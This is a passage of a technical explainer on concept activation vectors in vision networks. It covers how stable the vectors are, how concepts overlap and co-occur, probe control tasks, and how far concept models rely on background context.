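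The classifier's advantage in detection is less certain. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the two methods on Broden concepts in networks trained on ImageNet, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones. The difference of means was one or two percentage points more accurate than the SVM in six of the seven networks with results for both methods, and three points less accurate in the seventh. A likely reason is that 120 images are too few to estimate how hundreds of thousands of activations vary together, so the SVM cannot use this information as it does in the two-filter example. With so few images, an engineer should try both methods and compare them on held-out photographs.

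The difference of means averages out only variation that is uncorrelated with the concept. If photographs with arms also tend to be brighter, brightness becomes part of the vector, and adding more photographs of the same kind will not remove it.

### A region instead of a direction

Linear methods assume that the concept lies on one side of a flat boundary. If an activation is about −2 for distant cars, about 2 for nearby cars and about 0 for everything else, no single threshold separates the cars from the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022 for such cases. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) explains that this method replaces the linear classifier with a kernel SVM, which scores a new image by its similarity to the training images.

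The data are the same as for TCAV, images with and without the concept. A common measure of similarity is $k(a, a') = e^{-\|a-a'\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. With one training example at each of the three values and equal weights, the score is

$$s(a) = k(a, -2) + k(a, 2) - k(a, 0)$$

This gives about 0.98 at both −2 and 2, and about −0.96 at 0. The concept now occupies two separate regions, and the output score shows whether an image falls inside one of them.

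With this flexibility, there is no longer a single vector to compare with those of other concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples, whereas for the linear methods it grows in proportion to that number. A good score is also weaker evidence about the network itself, as with any non-linear concept model. A boundary of any shape still relies on the concept not overlapping with everything else, but Mikriukov and colleagues found that concepts often do overlap, for example cars and trucks.

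### One vector per image

Local concept embeddings (LoCE) use the linear model and masks of Net2Vec but train a new vector for each image. Each vector separates, say, the cars in one photograph from the rest of that photograph. This gives a cloud of vectors for each concept, and the cloud's shape can be studied. Averaging all the vectors gives one for the whole concept, and averaging a cluster gives one for a sub-type.

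Training on small random sets of images would be unlikely to reveal sub-types of a concept. Mikriukov and colleagues considered 100 images of a concept, 10 of which show a rare sub-type. The chance that a random set of 10 images includes at least 7 that show the sub-type is less than one in a million.

They tested the method on six networks and three datasets. They took 19 concepts (people, vehicles and animals) with 3,212 masks from COCO's validation images, and 20 concepts with 2,147 masks from PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. The third dataset was 165 photographs of capybaras, an animal not among the networks' training classes. Three of the networks were CNNs (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and YOLOv5) and three were transformer-based (ViT, SWIN and DETR). YOLOv5 and DETR are object detectors, and the others classify whole images.

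The table gives the mean IoU on COCO in a deep layer of each network, though not the last one.

| Network | Net2Vec | Each vector on its own image | Best-matching cluster average | Average of all vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| ViT | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| SWIN | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
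| DETR | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Single vectors score highest, but each was tested on the same image and mask it was trained on. Their scores show how well a linear model can fit one image and are little evidence of how it would do on new ones. The cluster averages beat Net2Vec in five of the six networks, but in the last layer that Mikriukov and colleagues tested, they did worse than Net2Vec in all three transformer-based networks. Their scores also rely on the best-matching cluster, and an engineer with a new photograph does not know in advance which cluster that will be. The average of all vectors did worse than Net2Vec in every layer of every network compared. Training one model on all the images is therefore the better choice for a single "arm" output, and LoCE is mainly useful for examining a concept before choosing one vector for it.

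In both detectors, the vectors for "car" fell into three groups, for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they formed only the first two groups. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the distant group is missing because classifiers train on photographs of single large objects and have coarse grids in their later layers. The researchers set the cut-off for the groups by hand, so the number of groups partly depends on their choice.

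The vectors for "truck" mixed with those for "car" and "bus". Mikriukov and colleagues examined the images in the mixed clusters and found two causes. Some regions were wrongly labelled as both truck and car. The label "truck" also covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, which look little alike, and the researchers suggest splitting it. Sorting the vectors by their distance from the rest of their concept revealed further mistakes, such as a capybara mask that contained only the animal's outline.

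The clusters for "person", which group people by activity such as tennis, skiing and surfing, are harder to interpret. Each vector separates a person from one background, so a "surfing" cluster may reflect the water as much as the pose. This sensitivity to background helps in finding similar scenes, but it means that a cluster is not always a sub-type of the concept.

### How far the vector moves

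TCAV-style training uses randomly drawn images, and a different draw gives a different vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images fixed, drew a new set of 60 random ImageNet images 30 times, and compared the resulting vectors. In ResNet-50, the mean cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept was 0.40 for the SVM and 0.82 for the difference of means. Across all the networks, the mean ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM and from 0.60 to 0.83 for the difference of means. On chest x-rays, with a different network, the figures were 0.46 and 0.79.

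A similarity of 0.40 is slightly below the 0.44 that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured between "sink" and "toilet". The set-ups differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that a cosine similarity between two concepts is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two vectors for the *same* concept are. The SVM's accuracy in ResNet-50 was still 87%, so good accuracy does not imply a stable vector.

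Part of the SVM's variation comes from its training. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a random training procedure, so two runs on identical data can give different vectors. Fixing the random seed would make the result reproducible, but it would hide how much the vector depends on the seed.

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how the variation shrinks as the number $N$ of random images grows. For the difference of means the argument is short. The concept images are fixed, so only the mean of the random images varies, and the variance of a mean of $N$ independent examples is the variance of one example divided by $N$. Adding this up over all activations gives

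$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the sum of the variances of the individual activations over the random images. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of logistic-regression vectors also falls in proportion to $1/N$ when $N$ is large. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vector settles on some limit and that random examples surround the concept's mean in every direction. They checked the result on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with $N$ between 10 and 300, and found roughly the same decline for SVMs and concept activation regions.

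A rough calculation shows what this means for cosine similarity. In a space with very many dimensions, the random deviations of two vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. If two vectors for the same concept have similarity $c$, then reducing the variance by a factor of $k$ should raise it to about

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/k}$$

For the difference of means in ResNet-50, using 240 random images instead of 60 would raise the similarity from 0.82 to about 0.95. Random images need no labels, so this would only take more computing time.

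Using more random images does not make up for poorly chosen concept images. As random images are added, the vector converges to a limit that depends on the concept images and on the collection the random images came from. An "arm" vector can therefore be very stable and still represent sleeves. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when trained on different datasets.

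### Stability tests on six CNNs

In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues examined a different source of variation by training each concept model 15 times from different starting conditions. They used 80 images per concept for training and 20 for testing. The concepts were "legs", "head" and "torso" for three detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD), and "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots" for three classifiers (ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet).

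Stability here is the mean cosine similarity between the 15 vectors multiplied by the mean F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed concepts and false alarms. The product is high only if the vectors are similar to each other and also detect the concept well.

The main comparison covered three kinds of vector: a full vector with a weight for every activation, one that averages each filter over all positions, and one that averages all filters at each position. Averaging over positions gave the most stable results overall. In the first YOLOv5 layer tested, it reached a stability of 0.73, compared with 0.20 for the full vector and 0.22 for averaging over filters. Cosine similarity in that layer was 0.98 for the position-averaged vectors and 0.35 for the full ones. Averaging over filters discards information about which filter responded, and it separated the concepts poorly in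 every network. The full vectors were sometimes more accurate than the position-averaged ones, especially in the classifiers.

For the detectors, Mikriukov and colleagues made concept images by cutting body parts out of COCO photographs and pasting them onto random noise. This removes the usual surroundings and probably makes the concepts easier to separate than they would be in a street scene. The ranking of the three kinds of vector is more likely to carry over to real photographs than the exact figures are.

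They also varied the number of concept images. More images made the vectors more stable, but 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise recommend at least 60 per concept.

### What to repeat and what to average

For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as computing resources allow. Splitting the random images into equal sets and averaging the resulting vectors doesn't improve stability, because the average equals the vector computed from all the images at once. Separate runs are still useful for measuring the variation, and they are quick with the difference of means. In ResNet-50, Schmalwasser and colleagues needed 1.1 seconds per vector with this method and 135 seconds with the SVM, so thirty runs take about half a minute with the difference of means and more than an hour with the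 SVM.

With a classifier, averaging does help. The random images are redrawn for each run, and the resulting vectors are scaled to length 1 and averaged. If the deviations are independent, the formula above gives a similarity of about 0.87 between two averages of ten SVM vectors whose similarity to one another is 0.40. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the class score. It can keep varying however large $N$ is, because some images lie close to the point where the effect of the step changes sign. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise computing the score in several runs, with a moderate number of random images in each, and averaging the results.

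The concept images should also be resampled, although the tests with redrawn random images kept them fixed. An engineer with 100 photographs of arms can train on several random selections of 60 and compare the vectors. This is the most useful repetition for models trained on masks, since their negative examples come from the same photographs and there is no separate random set to redraw. If the vectors fall into distinct groups instead of scattering around one direction, the engineer should inspect the photographs in each group before averaging the vectors, because the average would hide the differences between groups.

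## What concept vectors show about the network's representation

If the arm model scores well on held-out photographs and its vector hardly changes between runs, a weighted sum of the layer's filter outputs is enough to find arms. Schwalbe's 2022 review treats this score as a proxy for how well the layer encodes the concept. The score also depends on the size of the concept, the grid and the number of images, so scores for different layers or networks are comparable only if they come from the same masks and training settings.

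The weights are harder to interpret. If two filters always respond identically, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all produce the same scores, so a filter with a weight of zero may still carry information about arms. As the brightness example showed, a weight also depends on the scale of the filter's activations, and a negative weight may only cancel a disturbance. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore separates the decoding direction, which is the weight vector that detects a concept, from the encoding direction, along which the activations move when the concept appears. Most claims about how a network represents arms concern the encoding direction.

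### Single filters and combinations

Fong and Vedaldi doubted that a network has a separate filter for each concept, such as an "arm filter", because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts to represent. AlexNet's first layer, for example, has 64 filters, while Broden has masks for 682 concepts. For each concept, they chose the filter with the best set IoU on the training images and compared it on other images with a learned combination of all the layer's filters. They ran a second test with yes-or-no labels for 1,189 concepts, using each filter's average activation over the image. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single filter.

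| AlexNet layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking where the concept is | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The exceptions in the first row are the training failures described earlier, which mostly affected rare or tiny concepts. Rare concepts were also the main problem in the second test, where 103 of the 133 exceptions in layer 5 had at most 20 training images. The numbers in the first row fall in deeper layers. The coarser grids of those layers are a likelier cause than single filters becoming sufficient, because the numbers in the second row do not fall.

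In networks trained on labelled images, the combinations' mask scores were also two to four times as high as those of single filters. Part of this difference probably comes from the thresholding in Net2Vec, which lets each filter respond at only 0.5% of all positions. If a colour covers a tenth of the total area of the photographs, for example, a single filter can mark at most a twentieth of that colour, so its set IoU cannot exceed about 0.05. The second test is better evidence because it uses no such threshold, and the combinations still did at least as well as single filters for almost nine in ten concepts.

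Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the layer 5 filters with the largest weights and retraining. Masks for parts and materials were best with 8 filters, those for objects with 16, and those for colours with 128. The threshold may explain the surprisingly high number for colours, a simple property, because covering a tenth of the total area takes at least 20 filters. The number for parts is also doubtful because of the same training failures. For yes-or-no labels, most categories stopped improving at about 50 filters and scenes at about 15.

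Many concepts also share filters. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing is unavoidable there, with 64 filters for 682 concepts, but in the deeper layers many filters were not the best for any concept, so the sharing is uneven. Some shared filters have an obvious meaning. For example, filter 66 in layer 5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so calling it a "horse filter" would be misleading. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes a similar case in the brain, where the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

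*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proved that linear models need at least $k$ dimensions to read $k$ concepts correctly in every combination. No set of 682 linear models on 64 filters can therefore be right for all combinations, but they can still do well on photographs, where most combinations never occur.

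Researchers now assume that single units often respond to several unrelated things. A popular response is to train sparse autoencoders, which learn, without labels, a larger set of directions of which only a few are active at a time, in the hope that each will have one meaning. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) say there is only inconclusive evidence that these directions are easier to interpret than single neurons. They had a language model describe what activates each direction, then measured how well a language model could predict the activations from that description. In tests on three vision transformers, the usual quality measures did not agree with this score or with each other. The case against relying on single filters has thus held up since 2018, but it is still unclear which directions should replace them. The exact filter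 counts apply to AlexNet and are mainly of historical interest.

### Which concepts lie close together

In AlexNet's fifth layer, the nearest neighbours of "dog" among the vectors trained on masks were "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). Among the vectors Fong and Vedaldi trained on yes-or-no labels, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). The nearest neighbour of "bedroom" was "headboard" (0.90).

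The network and layer were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the labels and the training. A mask model separates dogs from the rest of the photograph, and nearly the same weights will pick out other furry animals. An image-level model separates photographs with dogs from those without, and most photographs that show a muzzle or a paw also show an animal. The 0.90 for "headboard" may reflect what bedroom photographs contain more than how AlexNet represents headboards.

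A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a layer keeps two concepts perfectly separate, so that a beard adds 1 to filter 1 and a necktie adds 1 to filter 2. Half the people in the photographs have beards and half wear neckties, but 75% of the bearded people wear one, compared with 25% of the others. The difference of means is then (1, 0.5) for "beard" and (0.5, 1) for "necktie", and

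$$\cos = \frac{1 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 1}{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

The two concepts are at right angles in the layer, yet their vectors are about as similar as "dog" and "cat".

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same effect in real networks. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity portraits in VGG16 and ResNet18. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar vectors, while "mustache" and "makeup", which rarely do, pointed in opposing directions. Erogullari and colleagues then trained the vectors further with an added penalty for every cosine that differs from zero:

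$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^{\top} - I\|^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so the entries of $CC^{\top}$ are the cosines between them. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. After 300 passes, the vectors were almost at right angles to each other. On average, they still ranked images with a concept above images without it about as well as before, although some concepts, such as "young", became harder to detect. When $\alpha$ was too large, detection collapsed.

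The same frozen network can yield concept vectors with large cosines between them or cosines near zero, at about the same accuracy. A high cosine between two vectors is evidence about the network only if it exceeds what the concepts' co-occurrence in the photographs would produce, so anyone interpreting a table of cosines should compare it with a table of co-occurrences.

Schwalbe compared the vectors for arm, hand, leg, foot and eye in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN. No two had a negative similarity, "hand" was relatively close to "arm" and "foot" to "leg", and "eye" differed most from the rest. These similarities agree with anatomy, but they are partly due to the labels. The hand and arm masks, for example, overlap because both include the wrist keypoint. The vectors also became less similar in later layers, which may be because those layers have more filters. Overlapping masks cannot explain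 this change, since the masks were the same for every layer.

### Adding and subtracting concepts

In word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Schwalbe's review states that Net2Vec and TCAV showed that this kind of arithmetic also works for concept vectors in vision networks. For Net2Vec, the evidence is four calculations by Fong and Vedaldi in AlexNet's fifth layer. In the best known, the nearest concept to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", with a cosine similarity of only 0.17, followed by "patio" and "greenhouse" at 0.10. "Tree" minus "wood" gave "plant" at 0.36. "Person" minus "torso" gave "foot" at 0.12 and "hand" at 0.10, but "grass" and "mountain pass" came next at 0.09.

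With all vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine for "sky" is

$$\frac{\cos(\text{grass}, \text{sky}) + \cos(\text{blue}, \text{sky}) - \cos(\text{green}, \text{sky})}{\|\text{grass} + \text{blue} - \text{green}\|}$$

If the three input vectors are at right angles, the denominator is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. If "sky" also has no similarity to the other two inputs, a similarity of 0.29 with "blue" would be enough to give 0.17. "Sky" could therefore come first just because skies are blue, even if the step from "green" to "grass" had nothing in common with the step from "blue" to "sky". With the input vectors at right angles, the result has a cosine of 0.58 with "grass", which is higher than the 0.17 for "sky", so the ranking presumably leaves out the input concepts.

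A cosine of 0.17 is also not large for a best match. The layer has 256 filters, and among 682 random directions in a space of that size, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.2 with it. Concept vectors are not random, so this is only a rough comparison. The expected answer did come first out of hundreds of candidates, which supports the result, but four selected examples don't establish a success rate. A convincing test would fix a long list of such analogies in advance and check whether the full calculation finds the answer more often than "blue" alone.

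In 2026, Uselis and colleagues tested more systematically whether concepts add up, using the networks' output vectors for whole images instead of classifier weights. If they do, the vector for an image of a small red square should be close to the sum of one part for "small", one for "red" and one for "square". They used image collections that contain such properties in many combinations, and estimated the part for "red" by averaging the vectors of all red images. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, the sums explained 40 to 60% of the variation, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between the directions for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Networks in which the sums fitted better were also better at recognising properties in new combinations.

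In current vision models, an image's representation is approximately the sum of vectors for the concepts it contains, at least when those concepts vary independently across images. But this sum leaves around half of the variation unexplained, and the result does not extend to the weights of classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, where grass, sky and colours occur together.

### Near and distant people

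A pedestrian detector has to recognise people at very different distances. If it represented the arms of nearby and distant people differently, an arm model trained mostly on one group could fail on the other. Schwalbe tested this in 2021 by sorting the people in COCO by estimated body height relative to the image into "far" (0.20 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71) and "close" (0.71 to 1.33, where part of the body may be outside the picture).

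Schwalbe first trained concept models for AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN on people of all sizes and scored them separately on each size group. The scores differed by no more than Schwalbe expected, given that IoU penalises errors on small areas more heavily. The comparison was informal, and IoU makes it hard to tell a real weakness with distant people from a measurement effect.

For AlexNet and VGG16, Schwalbe also trained a separate model for each size group. If the networks encoded distant arms differently, a model trained only on distant arms should detect them better than a general model trained on all sizes. In some cases it did worse. In the layers with the best scores, each group's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the general vector, and the vector for distant arms deviated the most. No weighted sum of the three group vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the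 general vector, so the general vector contains some information that the group vectors lack. Schwalbe concluded that the representation is mostly independent of size.

"Mostly" is accurate because a cosine of 0.7 is still an angle of about 45 degrees. Some similarity was to be expected because the general model's training images included those of each group. Schwalbe did not train separate models for Mask R-CNN, the only detector of the three. The test also left out people smaller than a fifth of the image height, so it does not show whether the result holds for the most distant pedestrians.

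In later studies, the vectors trained on single images, described in the previous section, formed separate groups for near and distant cars in two detectors. Uselis and colleagues also found that changing the size of a shape in simple drawings moved DINOv3's output along a nearly constant direction specific to size. A layer can thus encode size and still let one vector detect a shape at every size. So although Schwalbe's single "arm" vector works reasonably well across the tested sizes, the layer may still distinguish them.

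### Comparing networks through their concepts

One cannot directly compare the "arm" vector of one network with that of another, because the layers may have different numbers of filters and the order of the filters is arbitrary. Fong and Vedaldi instead made a table for each network of the cosine similarity between every pair of 501 concepts. They measured the distance between two networks by adding up the squared differences between their tables. Co-occurrence affects every table, but it is less of a problem when comparing networks because they all processed the same photographs.

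The analysis covered eleven networks. Among the vectors trained on yes-or-no labels, those from two AlexNets trained without image labels, one by tracking objects and one from sound, differed clearly from most others. Combining filters raised the mask scores five- to sixfold in the AlexNets trained without image labels, compared with two- to fourfold in the ordinary networks. This suggests that these AlexNets spread concepts over more filters.

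In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) compared individual layers. They trained a vector for the same concept in each of two layers, measured how similar 200 test images were to each vector, and correlated the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the images rank in nearly the same order in both layers. For "head", "torso" and "legs" in three detectors, the best-matching layers were at about the same relative depth, for instance halfway through each network. The exception was MobileNetV3, used in one of the detectors, where two separate regions resembled the same layers of the other networks. All three detectors had been trained on COCO. Mikriukov and colleagues selected the image patches for each concept using YOLOv5's activations, which may have favoured concepts that YOLOv5 represents well.

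More recent comparisons start from what a network has learned instead of a list of named concepts. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, split a network's activations for each class into ten components without using labels, then tested whether a linear model could predict the strength of each component from a second network's activations. As a check, they trained one network to associate a pink square with a particular duck and another to ignore the square, and the method found the "pink square" component only in the first. When they compared ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet, most components could be predicted from the other network, with correlations above 0.6. But ResNet-50 had a component for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer lacked. A comparison based on named concepts would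 have missed this difference unless someone had labeled that concept.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended this kind of comparison to 162 networks, 99 of them convolutional. They derived 50 dimensions for each network from the similarities between its representations of 22,248 object photographs, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Crowd workers then viewed the highest-scoring images for a sample of the dimensions. They found no recognisable content in 78% of the sampled dimensions that rarely recurred, compared with 4% of those that recurred most.

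This supports the older finding that different architectures learn similar concepts. But the dimensions specific to one network contributed about as much to its similarity structure as the shared ones, and people could seldom say what those specific dimensions contained. Since researchers can only label what they recognise, comparing networks by concepts such as "head" and "legs" probably makes them look more alike than they are.

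## Whether the score tracks the concept it is named after

An "arm" model that scores well on held-out photographs may still be detecting sleeves or torsos. Or it may detect arms correctly by learning to compute their location itself, even though the network never learned to represent them. In that case, the model is a useful arm detector but poor evidence of what the network represents.

### Checking what the concept model works out for itself

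Using a linear model limits this second problem but doesn't remove it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a model can learn on its own when applied to a language network. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 categories, from the vectors that the language network ELMo computes for a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random category, so "dog" might always belong to category 12. ELMo cannot have learned this assignment, so a classifier can succeed only by memorising it. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

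A linear classifier reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost nothing on the real task but made the classifier far better at learning an arbitrary one. Alain and Bengio had compared such classifiers to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

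This test works on images only if the random labels are attached to something that recurs in new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task only as random labels for inputs. If every photograph got its own random label, a linear model with 100,000 weights could fit 100 training photographs perfectly but would be right only half the time on new ones, as would any other model. A better control task would be to pick 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random, call them all "blick", and train a concept model to detect blicks. If it detects them in new photographs about as well as the arm model detects arms, a linear model can assemble almost any category from the layer, and the arm score is weak evidence that the network represents arms as such.

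Low selectivity does not show that the information is missing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no reason to penalise a classifier for being able to memorise, and that more complex classifiers give a better picture of what a representation contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially on a network with random weights, so it depends on the representation as well as the classifier. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing several concept models on one layer. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applies it outside language, to concepts of the board game Hex in the game-playing network AlphaZero.

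The other check is to train the same concept model on an untrained copy of the network. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through random layers cut a linear classifier's test error from 8% to 2%, so 98% accuracy on digits would not show that the network had learned anything.

This baseline varies a great deal between networks. Hermann and Lampinen read the letters with over 60% accuracy from an untrained AlexNet, but accuracy was only about 25% from an untrained ResNet-50. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), a network with three or more random layers at the bottom classified at close to chance even after its remaining layers were trained, partly because this training failed to converge. The untrained copy should therefore have the same architecture as the trained network, and the engineer should use the same layer in both.

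Training can even make a concept harder to decode from a network than it was before training. When Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images in which shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, it came to represent colour almost perfectly, but shape became harder to decode from some layers. A model trained to predict shape from such a layer could still do better than chance, but only by using information that random weights already provide. Accuracy on a later task can't replace these checks either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that post-hoc concept bottlenecks with random concept directions classify almost as well as those with learned ones.

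### Learning what accompanies the concept

Neither check detects a sleeve model, because a trained network may well have learned to represent sleeves. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Explaining Explainability*, using synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes so that they could control which properties occurred together. They trained a network on each of three versions of the images. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network, a small one in the second, and in the third were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. No test on images from the third version could show whether a "red" model detects the colour or the shape.

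The vectors also reflect which concepts exclude each other. Each shape had only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often had negative cosines with each other, so the "red" vector also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

A concept model's accuracy also depends on its negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in skin photographs and then trained concept models on 70 images per concept. With random images as negatives, the models for medical features such as irregular streaks were right only 50 to 65% of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, they were right 60 to 75% of the time. The models for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which come from the way the photographs were taken, reached 80 to 90%. If rulers happened to be more common in photographs of streaky lesions, a "streaks" model could easily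 come to depend on them, since they are much easier to detect.

### A concept model trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a concept model detects its concept when it is trained without any examples of it, only on images that an ordinary model had mistaken for the concept. They read the activations from the first block of ResNet-50's last stage, and chose objects from Broden that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image. To train the false-positive model for "horse", they contrasted 50 false positives of the ordinary horse model with the same 50 horse-free images used to train the ordinary model. They tested both models on 100 images with horses and 100 without.

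The false-positive models reached 74% accuracy without having seen the concept, against 81% for the ordinary models, so accuracy alone cannot establish alignment. It is less clear how much the ordinary models rely on context, because the cosine similarity of 0.62 between the two vectors could have other causes.

False positives can share more than context with the concept. For "car", the false positives showed roads and buildings, but for "dog", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that features of living animals caused them. Fur and muzzles are part of a dog, so a model that learned them from other animals is detecting something more relevant to the concept than background such as a lawn.

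Another is that both models used the same 50 horse-free images. Suppose that the labels meant nothing and that each vector was a difference of means, $a - n$ for one model and $b - n$ for the other, where $a$, $b$ and $n$ are the means of three random sets of 50 images. Measured from the overall mean, these three vectors have about the same length $\ell$, and in a space with very many dimensions they are nearly at right angles. This gives

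$$\cos(a-n,\; b-n) \approx \frac{n \cdot n}{\|a-n\|\,\|b-n\|} \approx \frac{\ell^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\ell \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\ell} = 0.5$$

Two meaningless vectors would thus have a similarity of about 0.5 just because they share the same negatives. Logistic regression may give a different figure, but shared negatives would still raise the similarity.

Selecting the images with the horse model raises the similarity further. The false positives are by definition images that lie far along the horse vector, so the vector of a model that separates them from other images will point partly the same way. This would happen even if the horse vector were random.

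Much of the 74% accuracy follows from the cosine, so it is not independent evidence. Suppose the horse model's scores form two equal bell curves, one for images with horses and one for images without. An accuracy of 81% then means the threshold is 0.88 standard deviations from the centre of each curve. If activations vary equally in all directions, and the rest of the false-positive vector contains no information about horses, its threshold is $0.62 \cdot 0.88 \approx 0.54$ standard deviations from each centre. That gives an accuracy of 71%, only slightly below the 74% that the false-positive models achieved.

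Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the 0.62 with the similarity between related concepts, which does not account for the shared negatives or the selection. A better control would be to train a model on random labels, collect its false positives in the same way and train a second model on them. Only the part of the 0.62 that exceeds the similarity between the two models' vectors would be evidence about context. Using new horse-free images for the false-positive model would remove the effect of the shared negatives.

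There is some visual evidence that context matters. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated synthetic images that maximise the "car" score and found vegetation and pieces of road in them. When they removed the part of the "car" vector that points along the false-positive vector, the vegetation and road became much less prominent.

### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also proposed three kinds of measurement that do not depend on the false-positive models. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they replaced with random images that do not contain the concept. A horse model that relies on pastures should do much worse on these images.

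The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for a concept comes from the place where the concept is. A linear model's score for an image is a sum, so one can split it into a contribution $\phi_i$ from each position of the activation map, with the constant spread evenly over the positions. With $m_i = 1$ where the mask shows the concept and 0 elsewhere, the score for an image is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i m_i \max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(\phi_i, 0)}$$

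If four positions contribute 3, 1, −2 and 1, and the horse is at the first, the segmentation score is 3/5, or 0.6, because only positive contributions count. If a model's positive contributions were spread evenly over the image, its score would equal the share of the image that the concept covers, so small concepts tend to have low scores.

The table gives averages over five repetitions for models trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. A "separate" model has different weights for each position, while a "shared" model uses the same weights everywhere. The combined model averages the vectors of the classifier and the mask-trained model.

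| Concept model | Weights | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | separate | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Classifier | shared | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | separate | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Difference of means | shared | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Trained on masks | separate | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Trained on masks | shared | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
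| Combined | separate | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 |
| Combined | shared | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 55% when the backgrounds changed, close to the 50% that guessing gives. This is stronger evidence of reliance on context than the cosine of 0.62. The models trained on masks lost the least accuracy and had the best hard accuracy, but that was still only about 60%. Their lead in segmentation score means less, because they were trained to match the masks that the score uses.

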